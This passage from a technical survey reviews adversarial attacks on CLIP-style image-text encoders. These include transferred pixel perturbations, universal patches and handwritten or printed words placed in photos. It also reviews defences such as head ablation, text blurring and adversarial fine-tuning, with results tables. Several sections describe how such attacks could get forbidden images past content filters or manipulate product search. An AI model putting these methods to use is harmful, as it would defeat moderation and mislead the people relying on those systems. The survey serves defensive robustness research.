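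The relevant column for a content filter is the image-only one, because an attacker can't rewrite the filter's prompts. The seller from section 1 is in a similar position, because he can't change what people type into the search box, although he can write what he likes beside his photo.

### Sliding crops

Zhang, Bai and Huang's 2025 Meticulous Adversarial Attack (MAA) focuses on the image. They argue that image perturbations transfer poorly because they depend on regions and features that matter only to the surrogate model. For instance, a vision transformer always divides an image into patches at the same positions, so a perturbation can come to depend on where the patch boundaries fall.

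MAA enlarges the perturbed photo by a factor of 1.25 to 2 in each direction, then slides a window across it and feeds each crop to the surrogate. Some crops differ by only a few pixels, less than the width of a patch. With $R$ for the set of crops and $f^{(l)}$ for the output of layer $l$, the attack minimises, in essence,

$$\sum_{x'\in R(x+\delta)}\Big[\sum_{l}\cos\big(f^{(l)}(x'),f^{(l)}(x)\big)+\cos\big(f(x'),g(t)\big)\Big]$$

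The first part makes each crop differ from the original photo at every layer, and the second moves the crop away from the caption. The attack takes 40 steps with a perturbation limit of 4/255, twice the limit Lu and colleagues used, and also replaces one word in each caption.

The next table gives image-to-text success rates on Flickr30K. The last column is MAA's rate minus the text-only rate, a rough guide to how much the image perturbation adds.

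| Made on | Tested on | Text only | MAA | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ResNet-50 | 35.3% | 77.1% | 41.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ResNet-101 | 30.3% | 73.1% | 42.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 24.8% | 54.4% | 29.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | ALBEF | 9.2% | 31.8% | 22.6 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | CLIP ResNet-50 | 35.5% | 70.5% | 35.0 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 27.1% | 36.8% | 9.7 |
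| CLIP ResNet-101 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 25.3% | 30.8% | 5.5 |
| ALBEF | TCL | 8.2% | 75.9% | 67.7 |
| ALBEF | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 25.0% | 39.1% | 14.1 |
| ALBEF | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 28.9% | 32.4% | 3.5 |

Perturbations transfer best by far between ALBEF and TCL, which share an architecture. CLIP ViT-B/16 is also a good surrogate for CLIP's convolutional encoders, which share its training data but not its architecture. Perturbations made on ResNet-101 work well on ResNet-50 but add little against the transformers.

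CLIP is much more sensitive than ALBEF to a replaced word, which raises the success rate of attacks transferred from ALBEF to CLIP ViT-B/16 (39.1%) above that of attacks transferred from CLIP ViT-B/16 to ALBEF (31.8%). Without that effect, attacks transfer better from CLIP to ALBEF.

A surrogate with the target's architecture isn't always the best choice. Against CLIP ResNet-50, MAA did better with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate than with ResNet-101, while SGA did better with ResNet-101 (49%, against 43% with ViT-B/16). Sliding crops may suit a transformer surrogate particularly well because they move the image across its patch borders.

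Here too, an attack counts as successful if it only knocks the photo's own captions out of first place. In the test on CLIP ViT-L/14, the attack pushed all of them out of the top ten just 26% of the time, about half as often as it pushed them out of first place.

Small differences in these results deserve little weight. Six entries for MAA's competitors, from three surrogates and four attacks, show the same pair of values (94.13% and 96.78%), which suggests copying errors. All six come from tests on the surrogate itself, so they don't affect the comparison above.

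#### Which part of MAA helps

Zhang, Bai and Huang also removed parts of the attack, using CLIP ViT-B/16 as the surrogate. (The full attack's rates differ slightly from those above, presumably because this was a separate run.)

| Version of MAA | CLIP ViT-L/14 | CLIP ResNet-101 | ALBEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enlarging or sliding | 25.5% | 38.8% | 12.6% |
| Enlarging only | 26.5% | 38.6% | 12.4% |
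| Sliding only | 42.6% | 62.3% | 22.9% |
| Both, without matching inner layers | 45.0% | 57.8% | 27.6% |
| Full attack | 54.4% | 72.2% | 32.5% |

Most of the gain comes from sliding, and enlarging the image alone does not help. DIM, an older technique that randomly resizes and pads the image, reached 42.1% on ViT-L/14 and 62.5% on ResNet-101 when it replaced MAA's crops. Padding also shifts the picture relative to the patch borders, which may be why both techniques work.

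Lu and colleagues had found DIM much less useful. Adding it to two older attacks prepared on ALBEF raised one attack's success on the CLIP models by about two points and lowered the other's by about seven. They used a different surrogate, fewer steps and half the budget, and their attacks did not match inner layers. Any of these could explain the difference.

### What VLATTACK and HQA-VLAttack assume

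The names of these two attacks are almost identical, but they need different kinds of access.

*VLATTACK* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a company has trained a public model further on private data. The attacker can query the company's version but has only the public model's weights. The public model serves as the surrogate, and it is about as close to the target as a surrogate can be because the target was trained from it. The attacker first perturbs the image so that its features change in every block of the public model. If the company's model still answers correctly, he tries replacing words, then alternates between changing the image and the text. He uses the queries to learn which combination works and when to stop.

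For CLIP, Yin and colleagues tested only the image encoder. They added a classification layer to the encoder, trained it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and attacked 5,000 correctly labelled images. The attack succeeded on 85.0% of them with CLIP ResNet-50 but only 15.7% with CLIP ViT-B/16. Three older attacks succeeded on 72% to 84% with the ResNet and 3% to 6% with the ViT.

This is more evidence that CLIP's convolutional encoders are easier targets, though further training may also have changed the transformer more than the ResNet. Testing the same images on the original encoders would have distinguished between these explanations. The target was also no longer a contrastive model in the usual sense, because a fixed layer had replaced the text prompts.

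*HQA-VLAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026; presented at NeurIPS 2025) needs no queries to the target. It starts from a weakness in earlier methods such as SGA, which lower a photo's cosine similarity with its own captions but unintentionally lower it with other photos' captions too. If all the similarities fall by the same amount, the ranking of captions stays the same and the attack fails.

Their attack therefore also pulls the photo towards the wrong captions. With $T_p$ for the photo's own captions and $T_n$ for those of other photos in the same batch of 16, it maximises

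$$\sum_{r}\Big[-10\sum_{t\in T_p}\cos\big(f(r(x+\delta)),g(t)\big)+\sum_{t\in T_n}\cos\big(f(r(x+\delta)),g(t)\big)\Big]$$

where $r$ runs over several image sizes. The search starts from an image that already differs from the original at every layer, with more weight on the layers whose output is closest to the final one. For the captions, the attack takes replacements from word vectors that someone has adjusted to keep synonyms close together and opposites apart. BERT, which SGA uses, looks only at context and might replace "love" with "hate".

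The table compares the methods on Flickr30K at the limit of 2/255, again for image-to-text search. DRA is a 2024 successor to SGA.

| Made on | Tested on | SGA | DRA | HQA-VLAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ResNet-101 | 38.8% | 45.5% | 74.1% |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 31.2% | 35.2% | 62.8% |
| ALBEF | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 33.4% | 39.1% | 52.2% |
| ALBEF | CLIP ResNet-101 | 34.9% | 41.4% | 59.6% |
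| CLIP ViT-B/16 | ALBEF | 13.4% | 12.5% | 25.1% |

These are large improvements, and HQA-VLAttack matches MAA's success on ResNet-101 with half the change to each colour value. But HQA-VLAttack uses a new text attack as well as a new image attack, and its main results don't include a success rate for the text attack alone. Its word lists include every word above a similarity threshold, which may give the attacker more choice than the ten candidates BERT proposes. The transfer from ResNet-101 to ViT-B/16 is the most surprising result, since MAA reached only 36.8% there with twice the limit on the change to each colour value, but some of that gain could well come from the changes to the captions.

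The definition of success also assumes an unusually powerful attacker. Liu, Xu and colleagues search for each altered photo's caption in a collection where every caption has been attacked. Someone who uploads one photo and one description to a shopping site has much less influence over the collection being searched.

### One pattern for all images

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each photo. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker computes once and can add to any photo.

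Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AdvCLIP*, designed a universal patch that covers 3% of the picture in the bottom right corner. On a 224 × 224 image, that is about 39 × 39 pixels, or 94 times the 16 pixels in section 2. A generator network learns to produce a patch that moves photos away from their original embeddings and from their captions. The loss also rewards changing which photos are near each other, so that whole groups of images get mixed up.

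Zhou and colleagues call their setting "quasi-black-box". The attacker has the exact encoder that the target uses but doesn't know the target's task or data. The AdvCLIP patch therefore has to transfer to new images and tasks, but not to a different encoder. The attacker still has to choose a surrogate dataset, and the two larger of the four datasets tended to give better patches.

Their "attack success rate" also differs from the one used elsewhere in this section. It is the number of points by which the retrieval score falls, so it is negative if the score rises. The table gives this fall for searches that start from a photo, on two small retrieval datasets.

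| Attack | ResNet-50, Pascal | ResNet-50, Wikipedia | ViT-B/16, Pascal | ViT-B/16, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five older universal perturbations, weakest | 1.0 | 1.5 | Below 0 | Below 0 |
| Five older universal perturbations, strongest | 8.0 | 8.2 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Older universal patch | 30.0 | 9.1 | 15.0 | 27.1 |
| AdvCLIP | 67.0 | 45.2 | 66.0 | 54.8 |

The patch also works on classifiers. With a classification layer on top of CLIP ViT-B/16, one patch lowered ImageNet accuracy by 88.8 points.

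The averages don't really support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that transformers are more vulnerable to the patch than ResNets, which would contradict the other studies. For patches trained on NUS-WIDE, the mean fall over the four retrieval datasets was 65 points for ViT-B/16, 48 for ResNet-50, 39 for ViT-B/32, 30 for ResNet-101 and 27 for ViT-L/14. ViT-B/16 was unusually weak, but ResNet-50 did worse than the other two transformers.

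A pattern that works on all images and on encoders it was not made on is much harder to find. Zhang, Bai and Huang tested ETU, a universal image perturbation they published in 2024. When made on CLIP ViT-B/16, it fooled that model 97.7% of the time in image-to-text search. It fooled ViT-L/14 only 8.2% of the time, ResNet-101 7.8% and ResNet-50 12.5%.

### Does CLIP resist transferred images?

Several of these results make CLIP look robust. In Lu and colleagues' tests, with a limit of 2/255, plain image perturbations from other models changed CLIP's first result in at most about 10% of image-to-text searches. With twice that limit, Zhang, Bai and Huang measured a rate of at most 23%. Some attacks seem to have backfired. When prepared on ALBEF and tested on CLIP ViT-B/16, Co-Attack, an older method that changes photo and caption together, succeeded less often (23.6%) than replacing words alone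 (29.3%). Six of the 40 results for AdvCLIP's five older perturbations were negative.

Zhou and colleagues offer three reasons for the negative results: CLIP's robustness after training on 400 million pairs, the attacker's limited knowledge, and perturbations that accidentally make a photo more like CLIP's training data. They did not test any of these. The third seems unnecessary, because a perturbation that does almost nothing should still produce small changes in either direction. The Pascal figures all move in steps of half a point, as they would with 200 test queries, so a one-point change would be two queries.

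General robustness is hard to reconcile with the results of attacks that use CLIP's own weights. With those weights and a perturbation limit of 2/255, SGA and HQA-VLAttack succeed on 99% to 100% of searches. AdvCLIP's patch also severely degraded the same two encoders that had resisted the older perturbations.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, altered images to fool a classifier, but kept a change only if most models in a group that included CLIP still gave the original label. On the resulting ImageNet pictures, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 30.6%. Many altered images therefore fool an ordinary classifier but not the group. This doesn't show how often CLIP itself resists such images, because the procedure discarded the changes that fooled the group, and the other models could outvote CLIP.

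Much of the apparent resistance is due to weak attacks. With CLIP ViT-B/16 as the surrogate and a limit of 4/255, plain image perturbations fooled ResNet-101 8.9% of the time, and the image part of SGA alone fooled it 15.3% of the time. On the same pair of models, MAA's image perturbation added about 43 percentage points to the text-only rate. Zhou and colleagues probably computed the older universal perturbations on the CLIP encoders they attacked. If so, those perturbations must also have failed mainly because they were weak.

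Transfer also depends on how similar the two models are, since even MAA added only 14 points from ALBEF to CLIP ViT-B/16. Similarity can't explain everything, because perturbations prepared on ViT-B/16 fooled CLIP ViT-L/14 less often than they fooled the two ResNets, although ViT-L/14 is also a transformer and has the same training data. Its greater size or smaller patches may give it some real protection, as they may have for AltCLIP in section 2.

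None of these transfer studies attacked ALIGN, AltCLIP or GroupViT. The low transfer rates to ViT-L/14 don't protect AltCLIP, since an attacker can use its public image encoder directly. The public ALIGN model shares neither training data nor architecture with CLIP's transformers, so perturbations prepared on CLIP ViT-B/16 would probably give results closer to those on ALBEF than to those on CLIP's ResNets.

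## Attacks with visible text

In a typographic attack, the attacker writes a word on a piece of paper and puts it next to the object being photographed. Contrastive models learn to recognise written words during training, so the word moves the image's embedding towards the word's text embedding. Unlike a transfer attack, this requires no surrogate model or gradient.

Most contrastive models are vulnerable to attacks with visible text, and OpenAI's are among the easiest to fool. In the largest test with real photos, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 matched the photo to the word on a handwritten note, instead of the object beside it, 60% of the time.

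### Why contrastive models learn to read

Pictures on the web often contain words that their captions repeat, such as the title on a book cover or the name above a shop. In training, the model has to find each picture's caption among thousands of others, and the surest way to do this for a photo of a shop front is to read the sign. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2025) attributes the models' bias towards text to such captions.

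*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports single units in CLIP's image encoder that respond both to a thing and to its written name. One responds to spiders, Spider-Man and the word "spider". Another, described in OpenAI's *multimodal neurons* announcement, responds to piggy banks and to "$$$", so dollar signs pasted over a dog can change its label to "piggy bank". The pasted text doesn't have to name the target class, as long as its meaning is close.

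The word can also change the label without hiding the object. Suppose a note reading "pizza" raises the dog photo's cosine similarity with the "pizza" prompt to 0.30 and lowers its similarity with "dog" from 0.30 to 0.27. The photo still matches "dog" nearly as well as before, but the model now labels it "pizza".

The attacker only has to guess which labels or search terms the system uses. The seller from section 1 could write his chosen search terms on the photo.

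### The first measurements

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues pasted eight copies of a word onto each of 1,000 ImageNet photos, always in the same places. They used a CLIP ResNet with a classification layer trained on its output. Without the words, this model labelled 74.2% of photos correctly. An attack succeeded if the top label became the target class. The table shows four of the attacks.

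| Added text | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

Goh and colleagues' most effective attacks succeeded 97% of the time. A typical word would probably do worse, because the researchers searched for words that worked by trying short class names and checking which text the neurons responded to. The attacks also changed over 200 times the share of pixels that Botocan and colleagues allowed.

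Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Fort's *Pixels still beat text* pasted handwritten class names onto CIFAR-10 pictures. When every sticker named the correct class, CLIP's accuracy on the 10,000 test pictures rose from 87.37% to 100%, which shows how much weight CLIP gives to a word when it has only ten labels to choose from. Fort showed stickers with wrong names only as examples, without a success rate.

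He then used gradients to perturb pictures that already had a sticker. In one example, a sticker had changed a bird's label to "deer", and a barely visible perturbation changed it again to "automobile". The attack worked almost as well when he left the sticker's pixels unchanged, but often failed when he changed only those pixels.

When Fort alternated pixel perturbations with text, the label generally followed whichever change came last, although the title of his post suggests that perturbations are stronger. His perturbations also required the model's weights, so the sticker is a much easier attack for someone who doesn't have them.

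### Handwritten notes against 99 encoders

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested 99 contrastive encoders on 1,162 photos taken by nine people. Each photo shows an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word on it. The set covers 660 objects and 206 words. The researchers also made two edited versions of each photo, one with the note blanked out and one with the word reprinted in a computer font.

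The encoder had to choose between two labels, the object and the word on the note. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy, so a lower score means the encoder usually chose the word. The table gives accuracy for some of the encoders. LAION-2B and DataComp are public collections of web images, and WebLI is Google's private one.

| Encoder | Training data | Blank note | Handwritten word | Printed word |
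|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | OpenAI | 97.8% | 36.6% | 22.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 96.5% | 60.8% | 33.6% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 97.6% | 39.7% | 20.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 98.5% | 74.7% | 56.2% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 99.1% | 62.5% | 48.2% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 99.4% | 70.9% | 58.9% |
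| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | DataComp | 98.9% | 79.3% | 64.2% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp | 99.5% | 60.4% | 53.0% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |

Across all 99 encoders, handwritten words lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average and printed words by 36. At least 13 of the encoders had so little training that the handwritten words changed their accuracy by less than two points, presumably because these encoders barely recognize text. Without those 13, the average drop for handwriting would be about 30 points.

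Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that printed words are a good substitute for handwriting in tests. Among encoders with over 90% accuracy on blank notes, handwriting fooled the encoder on an average of 359 photos, and print fooled it on 341 of those. But print also fooled it on another 154, perhaps because print is easier to read, so tests with printed words overstate the effect of a handwritten note.

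The study has no results for ALIGN, AltCLIP or GroupViT. AltCLIP uses the image encoder of OpenAI's ViT-L/14, one of the weakest models in the table. Its different text encoder, XLM-R, probably doesn't help much, since OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14 scored 63.0% with its original text encoder and a version with XLM-R scored 63.7%. So AltCLIP is probably one of the easiest models to fool with a written note, even though it is relatively resistant to pixel attacks.

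No test newer than SCAM seems to cover as many encoders. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of text stickers and a household robot that uses CLIP, still describes SCAM as the largest real-world dataset of its kind.

### What makes an encoder more vulnerable

Training data greatly affects robustness to visible text. A ViT-B/16 trained on CommonPool, a large pool of web pairs, scored 88.7% on the handwritten notes. Another, with the same amount of training but only on pairs to which OpenAI's ViT-L/14 gave a high cosine similarity, scored 71.2%. Westerhoff and colleagues think the filter passes on the weakness of OpenAI's model. A model that can read text in images will give high similarity scores to pictures that contain their own captions, so the filter probably selects more of them.

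The 88.7% doesn't necessarily make the unfiltered model a good choice. The model may just be worse at reading, since it processed about 1 billion image-text pairs in training, compared with about 34 billion for the LAION-2B version.

The two 2025 studies disagree about whether larger encoders are more vulnerable to added text. Qraitem and colleagues found that they are, while Westerhoff and colleagues found no clear relationship. Qraitem and colleagues compared ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, whose patches also shrink from 32 to 14 pixels. Among OpenAI's models in SCAM, accuracy drops by 21 points from ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16, which have the same number of layers, and doesn't drop further for the much larger ViT-L/14. This suggests that patch size matters more than encoder size, perhaps because smaller patches make letters easier to distinguish. Patch size can't be the whole explanation, since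 ViT-bigG/14 did better than ViT-L/14 with the same patch size and training data.

SigLIP is consistently more robust. All the versions trained on WebLI scored between 81% and 90% on handwritten notes. SigLIP's loss scores each image-text pair separately instead of comparing the texts in a batch, which may make the model less likely to learn to read text in images, but training on WebLI could also explain the difference. Westerhoff and colleagues compared CLIP and SigLIP versions with the same listed training data, but they had only two pairs of models. SigLIP scored one point higher than CLIP in the pair of smaller models and 12 points higher in the pair of larger ones.

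### Logos and misspelled words

Graphics and text other than class names can have the same effect, so a defender who only looks for class names in uploaded pictures could miss some attacks. Qraitem and colleagues extracted 87,000 logos and pieces of text from a public image collection, leaving out any text that matched a class name. They pasted these onto photos from classes other than the target, using ten photos per class, and kept the logos and text that most often produced the target label. Each pasted item covered about a tenth of the image.

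Misspellings such as "senors" for "senior" and "J^P^N" for "Japan" worked well, as did red and white logos for "Japan". The best attacks reached success rates of about 90%, and combinations of text and graphics came close to 100%. Qraitem and colleagues counted only photos that the model still labelled correctly with a blank mask in the same place, to make sure that an attack hadn't succeeded by covering something important.

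Some of these tasks had only two labels, such as smiling or not smiling, which makes a targeted attack much easier than with ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Searching for effective logos or misspellings also requires a model to query, unlike attacking with an obvious word. The attacker can query a different model from the target, because many of the logos and misspellings also worked on other encoders, though less well on SigLIP.

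As a defence, Qraitem and colleagues added a description of the text or logo to the prompts, like "a photo of a dog with 'cat' written on it". This reduced the attacks' success rates by at most 15%.

### Remedies and what they cost

Removing text from training images, or dropping pairs whose captions repeat it, would address the cause. The CommonPool results suggest that the choice of training pairs can make a large difference, but they don't isolate the effect of text. That effect could be tested directly by training two encoders on the same pictures, with the text blurred for one of them, and measuring their robustness and ability to read.

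An existing encoder may not need retraining, because it still encodes the object. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336-pixel resolution scored only 33.9% on SCAM's images with handwritten notes. LLaVA passes the same encoder's outputs for individual image patches to a language model, and the largest LLaVA version tested scored 84.9%.

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) disables the parts of the encoder that pass on text. A vision transformer collects information about the whole image in one extra token, through units called attention heads that draw on different patches. Hufe and colleagues added text to the bottom of 10,000 photos and ranked the heads by how much they drew on that area. They switched heads off in that order, skipping any whose removal didn't improve robustness, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by a full percentage point. This removed 8 of 144 heads in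 ViT-B and 29 of 288 in ViT-L.

They also tried a simpler defence, which detects text and blurs it before the picture reaches the encoder. The table gives accuracy on photos from 100 ImageNet classes, each with a wrong class name printed on it. The last two columns show how often the encoder picked the right word from a short list when shown a picture of it.

| OpenCLIP encoder | No defence | Heads off | Text blurred | Reading, original | Reading, heads off |
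|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 55.5% | 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 63.5% | 51.3% |
| ViT-G | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 65.1% | 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 74.8% | 54.5% |

Switching off heads roughly halves the two smaller encoders' ability to read text. That loss would matter for a shop whose customers search for brand names on packaging, but hardly at all for a medical model that classifies skin lesions. In one of Hufe and colleagues' tests, added words lowered such a model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and the defence raised it to 81.4%.

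Blurring worked better on all five encoders and changed accuracy on unattacked photos by at most 0.3 points. Hufe and colleagues object that blurring has to run on every picture, while their method changes the encoder only once. But with blurring, a content filter can still use the text in a picture by checking the detected words separately. Blurring may work less well outside this test, where all the text was in one of three common computer fonts, because a detector could miss handwriting or distorted letters.

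Defense-Prefix, an earlier method by Azuma and Matsui, adds a learned token to the text prompts and leaves the image encoder unchanged. Hufe and colleagues compared it with their own method on three sets of real photos, using ViT-L. Defense-Prefix scored lower on two of them (62.2% against 71.0%, and 71.8% against 76.4%) and much higher on the third (82.8% against 60.6%), which has only 180 photos and eight attack words.

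Hufe and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get around their defence, arguing that this isn't feasible because nobody can compute a gradient for adding a word. But an attacker doesn't need a gradient. Qraitem and colleagues found their logos and misspellings by trial and error, and an attacker could search the same way for text that fools an encoder with its reading heads switched off.

Two papers propose other ways to find the parts of CLIP that process text in images. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) reports that ranking heads by attention, as Hufe and colleagues do, becomes less reliable in deeper models. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports substantial gains in classification and in larger models that answer questions about pictures.

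### Is a visible word an adversarial example?

Fort thinks a sticker with a word on it shouldn't count as a traditional adversarial attack. Goh and colleagues compare it to adversarial patches, which are conspicuous printed stickers that make a network mistake an object for, say, a toaster. A person would still identify the object correctly in both cases, so both count as adversarial if that is the only requirement, but not if the change must also be imperceptible.

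The prompts in SCAM include "a photo of a taxi", which is a wrong description of a photo that shows a clock and a note reading "taxi". Choosing that prompt is therefore a mistake, even though CLIP learned to match pictures with captions and a caption for this photo might well mention the word "taxi". If ambiguity about whether to name the object or the text were the main problem, prompts that mention the written word should also have helped more than they did in Qraitem and colleagues' tests, although CLIP may be poor at interpreting such sentences.

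Sometimes a false label would mislead a person too. Someone who sees a closed tin marked "tea" has little else to go on, so it is reasonable for a model to answer "tea". Even when people can see the right answer, conflicting words slow them down and cause some errors, as in the Stroop test, where they name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. CLIP had a very high error rate on the same task.

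A written note beside forbidden content can get it past a filter while leaving the content in full view. The note is easier to catch than a faint perturbation, but only if a moderator or a text detector checks the picture.

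## Hardened models under black-box attack

A content filter can look for written words before it classifies a picture. Faint perturbations are harder to spot, so defences against them usually change the model. Researchers either train the image encoder on perturbed images or correct its output while the model is in use.

Training protects against small perturbations but lowers accuracy on most ordinary pictures. The defence in *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025), which corrects the output, kept only about 3% accuracy under a black-box attack. The paper had reported 91% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which made the defence seem far more effective than training, but a coding error had weakened the attack in its test.

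### Training on perturbed images

Adversarial training uses PGD, a gradient attack, to search for the most harmful change to each training image within a size limit, then adjusts the weights so that the model handles the changed image correctly. This takes a lot of compute, so most work on CLIP briefly fine-tunes the public weights.

TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses labelled images from ImageNet. With $p_y$ for the probability of the correct class, it adjusts the image encoder $f$ to solve

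$$\min_f \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big[-\log p_{y_i}(x_i+\delta_i)\big]$$

The only texts in TeCoA's loss are the prompts for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) argue that training can therefore badly distort an image's similarity to any other text, which would explain TeCoA's poor accuracy on other datasets. The loss also ignores the embedding's length, which can therefore drift. This doesn't matter for zero-shot classification, but it does for models such as LLaVA, which use the embedding without rescaling it.

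Their own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), needs no labels or texts. It keeps a copy of the original encoder, $f_0$, and solves

$$\min_f \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|f(x_i+\delta_i)-f_0(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

The perturbed image should get the same embedding that the original encoder gives the clean one. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if the two encoders give an image similar embeddings, its cosine with any text $t$ also stays similar:

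$$\big|\cos(f(x),g(t))-\cos(f_0(x),g(t))\big|\le\frac{2\,\|f(x)-f_0(x)\|_2}{\|f_0(x)\|_2}$$

The same bound holds if the image on the left-hand side is perturbed. In the dog example from section 1, the gap between the top two cosines was 0.03, so the label can't change if both cosines move by less than 0.015. The bound guarantees this only if the embedding moves by less than 0.75% of its length, so small errors left after training can still change a label when two classes are close.

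Schlarmann and colleagues trained for two passes over ImageNet with ten PGD steps per image, which took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. They used budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, and the resulting models are called TeCoA-2, TeCoA-4, FARE-2 and FARE-4 here.

Because FARE is designed to preserve the original embeddings, its version of ViT-L/14 could probably replace the one inside AltCLIP without changing AltCLIP's text encoder. That would be an easy way to harden one of the models that Botocan and colleagues attacked.

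### Training from scratch

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, suspected that fine-tuning on a dataset as small as ImageNet leads to overfitting. They trained a new model, Delta-CLIP, on perturbed web images from DataComp-1B. They perturbed each image to make it match the wrong captions in its batch.

Most of the training used small images and weak attacks to save computation. The model first trained on about 5.12 billion samples at 112 × 112 pixels, with two attack steps each. It then trained on 512 million at 224 × 224 with three steps and 128 million at 336 × 336 with four. The budget was 4/255 until the last stage, which used 8/255. Wang and colleagues trained the text encoder beforehand on clean data and froze it. The run took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

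The table gives accuracy before and after two gradient attacks of 100 steps each, with a budget of 4/255. EuroSAT consists of satellite images.

| Model | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Stanford Cars | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.5% → 0% | 95.6% → 0% | 77.9% → 0% | 62.6% → 0% |
| TeCoA-2 | 80.1% → 35.7% | 86.9% → 19.9% | 50.2% → 6.5% | 26.0% → 7.7% |
| TeCoA-4 | 74.9% → 42.5% | 78.4% → 29.7% | 37.8% → 8.5% | 22.5% → 6.5% |
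| FARE-2 | 74.5% → 17.4% | 89.0% → 12.1% | 70.5% → 5.0% | 25.3% → 0.3% |
| FARE-4 | 70.8% → 35.4% | 76.3% → 27.2% | 63.8% → 12.7% | 18.2% → 11.1% |
| Delta-CLIP ViT-H/14 | 74.8% → 60.0% | 95.1% → 68.0% | 91.7% → 88.0% | 37.8% → 5.0% |

(The zeros for OpenAI's model come from its 336-pixel version.)

TeCoA-2 beats the original CLIP on clean ImageNet images because it trained on ImageNet's labels, but it loses 28 points on Stanford Cars. FARE-2 loses only seven there. All the hardened models lose at least 24 points on clean satellite images, and Delta-CLIP is less robust on satellite images than either TeCoA model.

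Delta-CLIP is otherwise far ahead, but the comparison is uneven because it has a larger encoder, larger input images and different training data. An ordinary OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 scores 89.6% on clean images from Stanford Cars, so the choice of web data probably explains much of Delta-CLIP's clean accuracy on that dataset. It can't explain Delta-CLIP's 88.0% accuracy under attack, because ordinary models with good clean accuracy still fall to zero.

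Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, applied both fine-tuning methods to three smaller OpenCLIP encoders. Averaged over 13 datasets other than ImageNet, FARE lowered clean accuracy by 11 to 17 points and TeCoA by 15 to 24, but TeCoA was two to three points more robust at 4/255. With either method, the convolutional encoder ConvNeXt-B did better than both transformers before and after the attack. This is further evidence that convolutional encoders are not always more vulnerable than transformers.

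### Photos that mislead models without an attack

ImageNet-A is a collection of natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered photos chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that hardened models do worse on these photos than standard models. Results on ObjectNet, the set of objects in unusual positions from section 4, are similar.

| Model | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
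|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 70.8% | 68.9% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 46.5% | 59.9% |
| FARE-2 | 40.6% | 53.4% |
| FARE-4 | 23.7% | 43.9% |
| TeCoA-2 | 32.5% | 47.6% |
| TeCoA-4 | 19.8% | 39.6% |
| Delta-CLIP ViT-H/14 | 46.1% | 63.3% |

TeCoA-4 is nearly as accurate as the original CLIP on ordinary ImageNet photos (74.9% against 75.5%) but 51 points less accurate on ImageNet-A. Testing clean accuracy only on ImageNet would miss this loss.

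Wang and colleagues blame overfitting to ImageNet, but larger perturbations in training evidently do harm too. TeCoA-2 and TeCoA-4 trained on the same images and differ only in the size of the perturbations, yet TeCoA-4 scores 13 points lower on ImageNet-A. For FARE, the same increase lowers the score by 17 points.

It is unclear whether training from scratch avoids this harm, because the evaluation lacks a control model of Delta-CLIP's size trained on the same data without perturbations. On ImageNet-A, Delta-CLIP does about as well as the ordinary OpenCLIP model and much worse than OpenAI's model, but Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI's private training data tends to help on this test.

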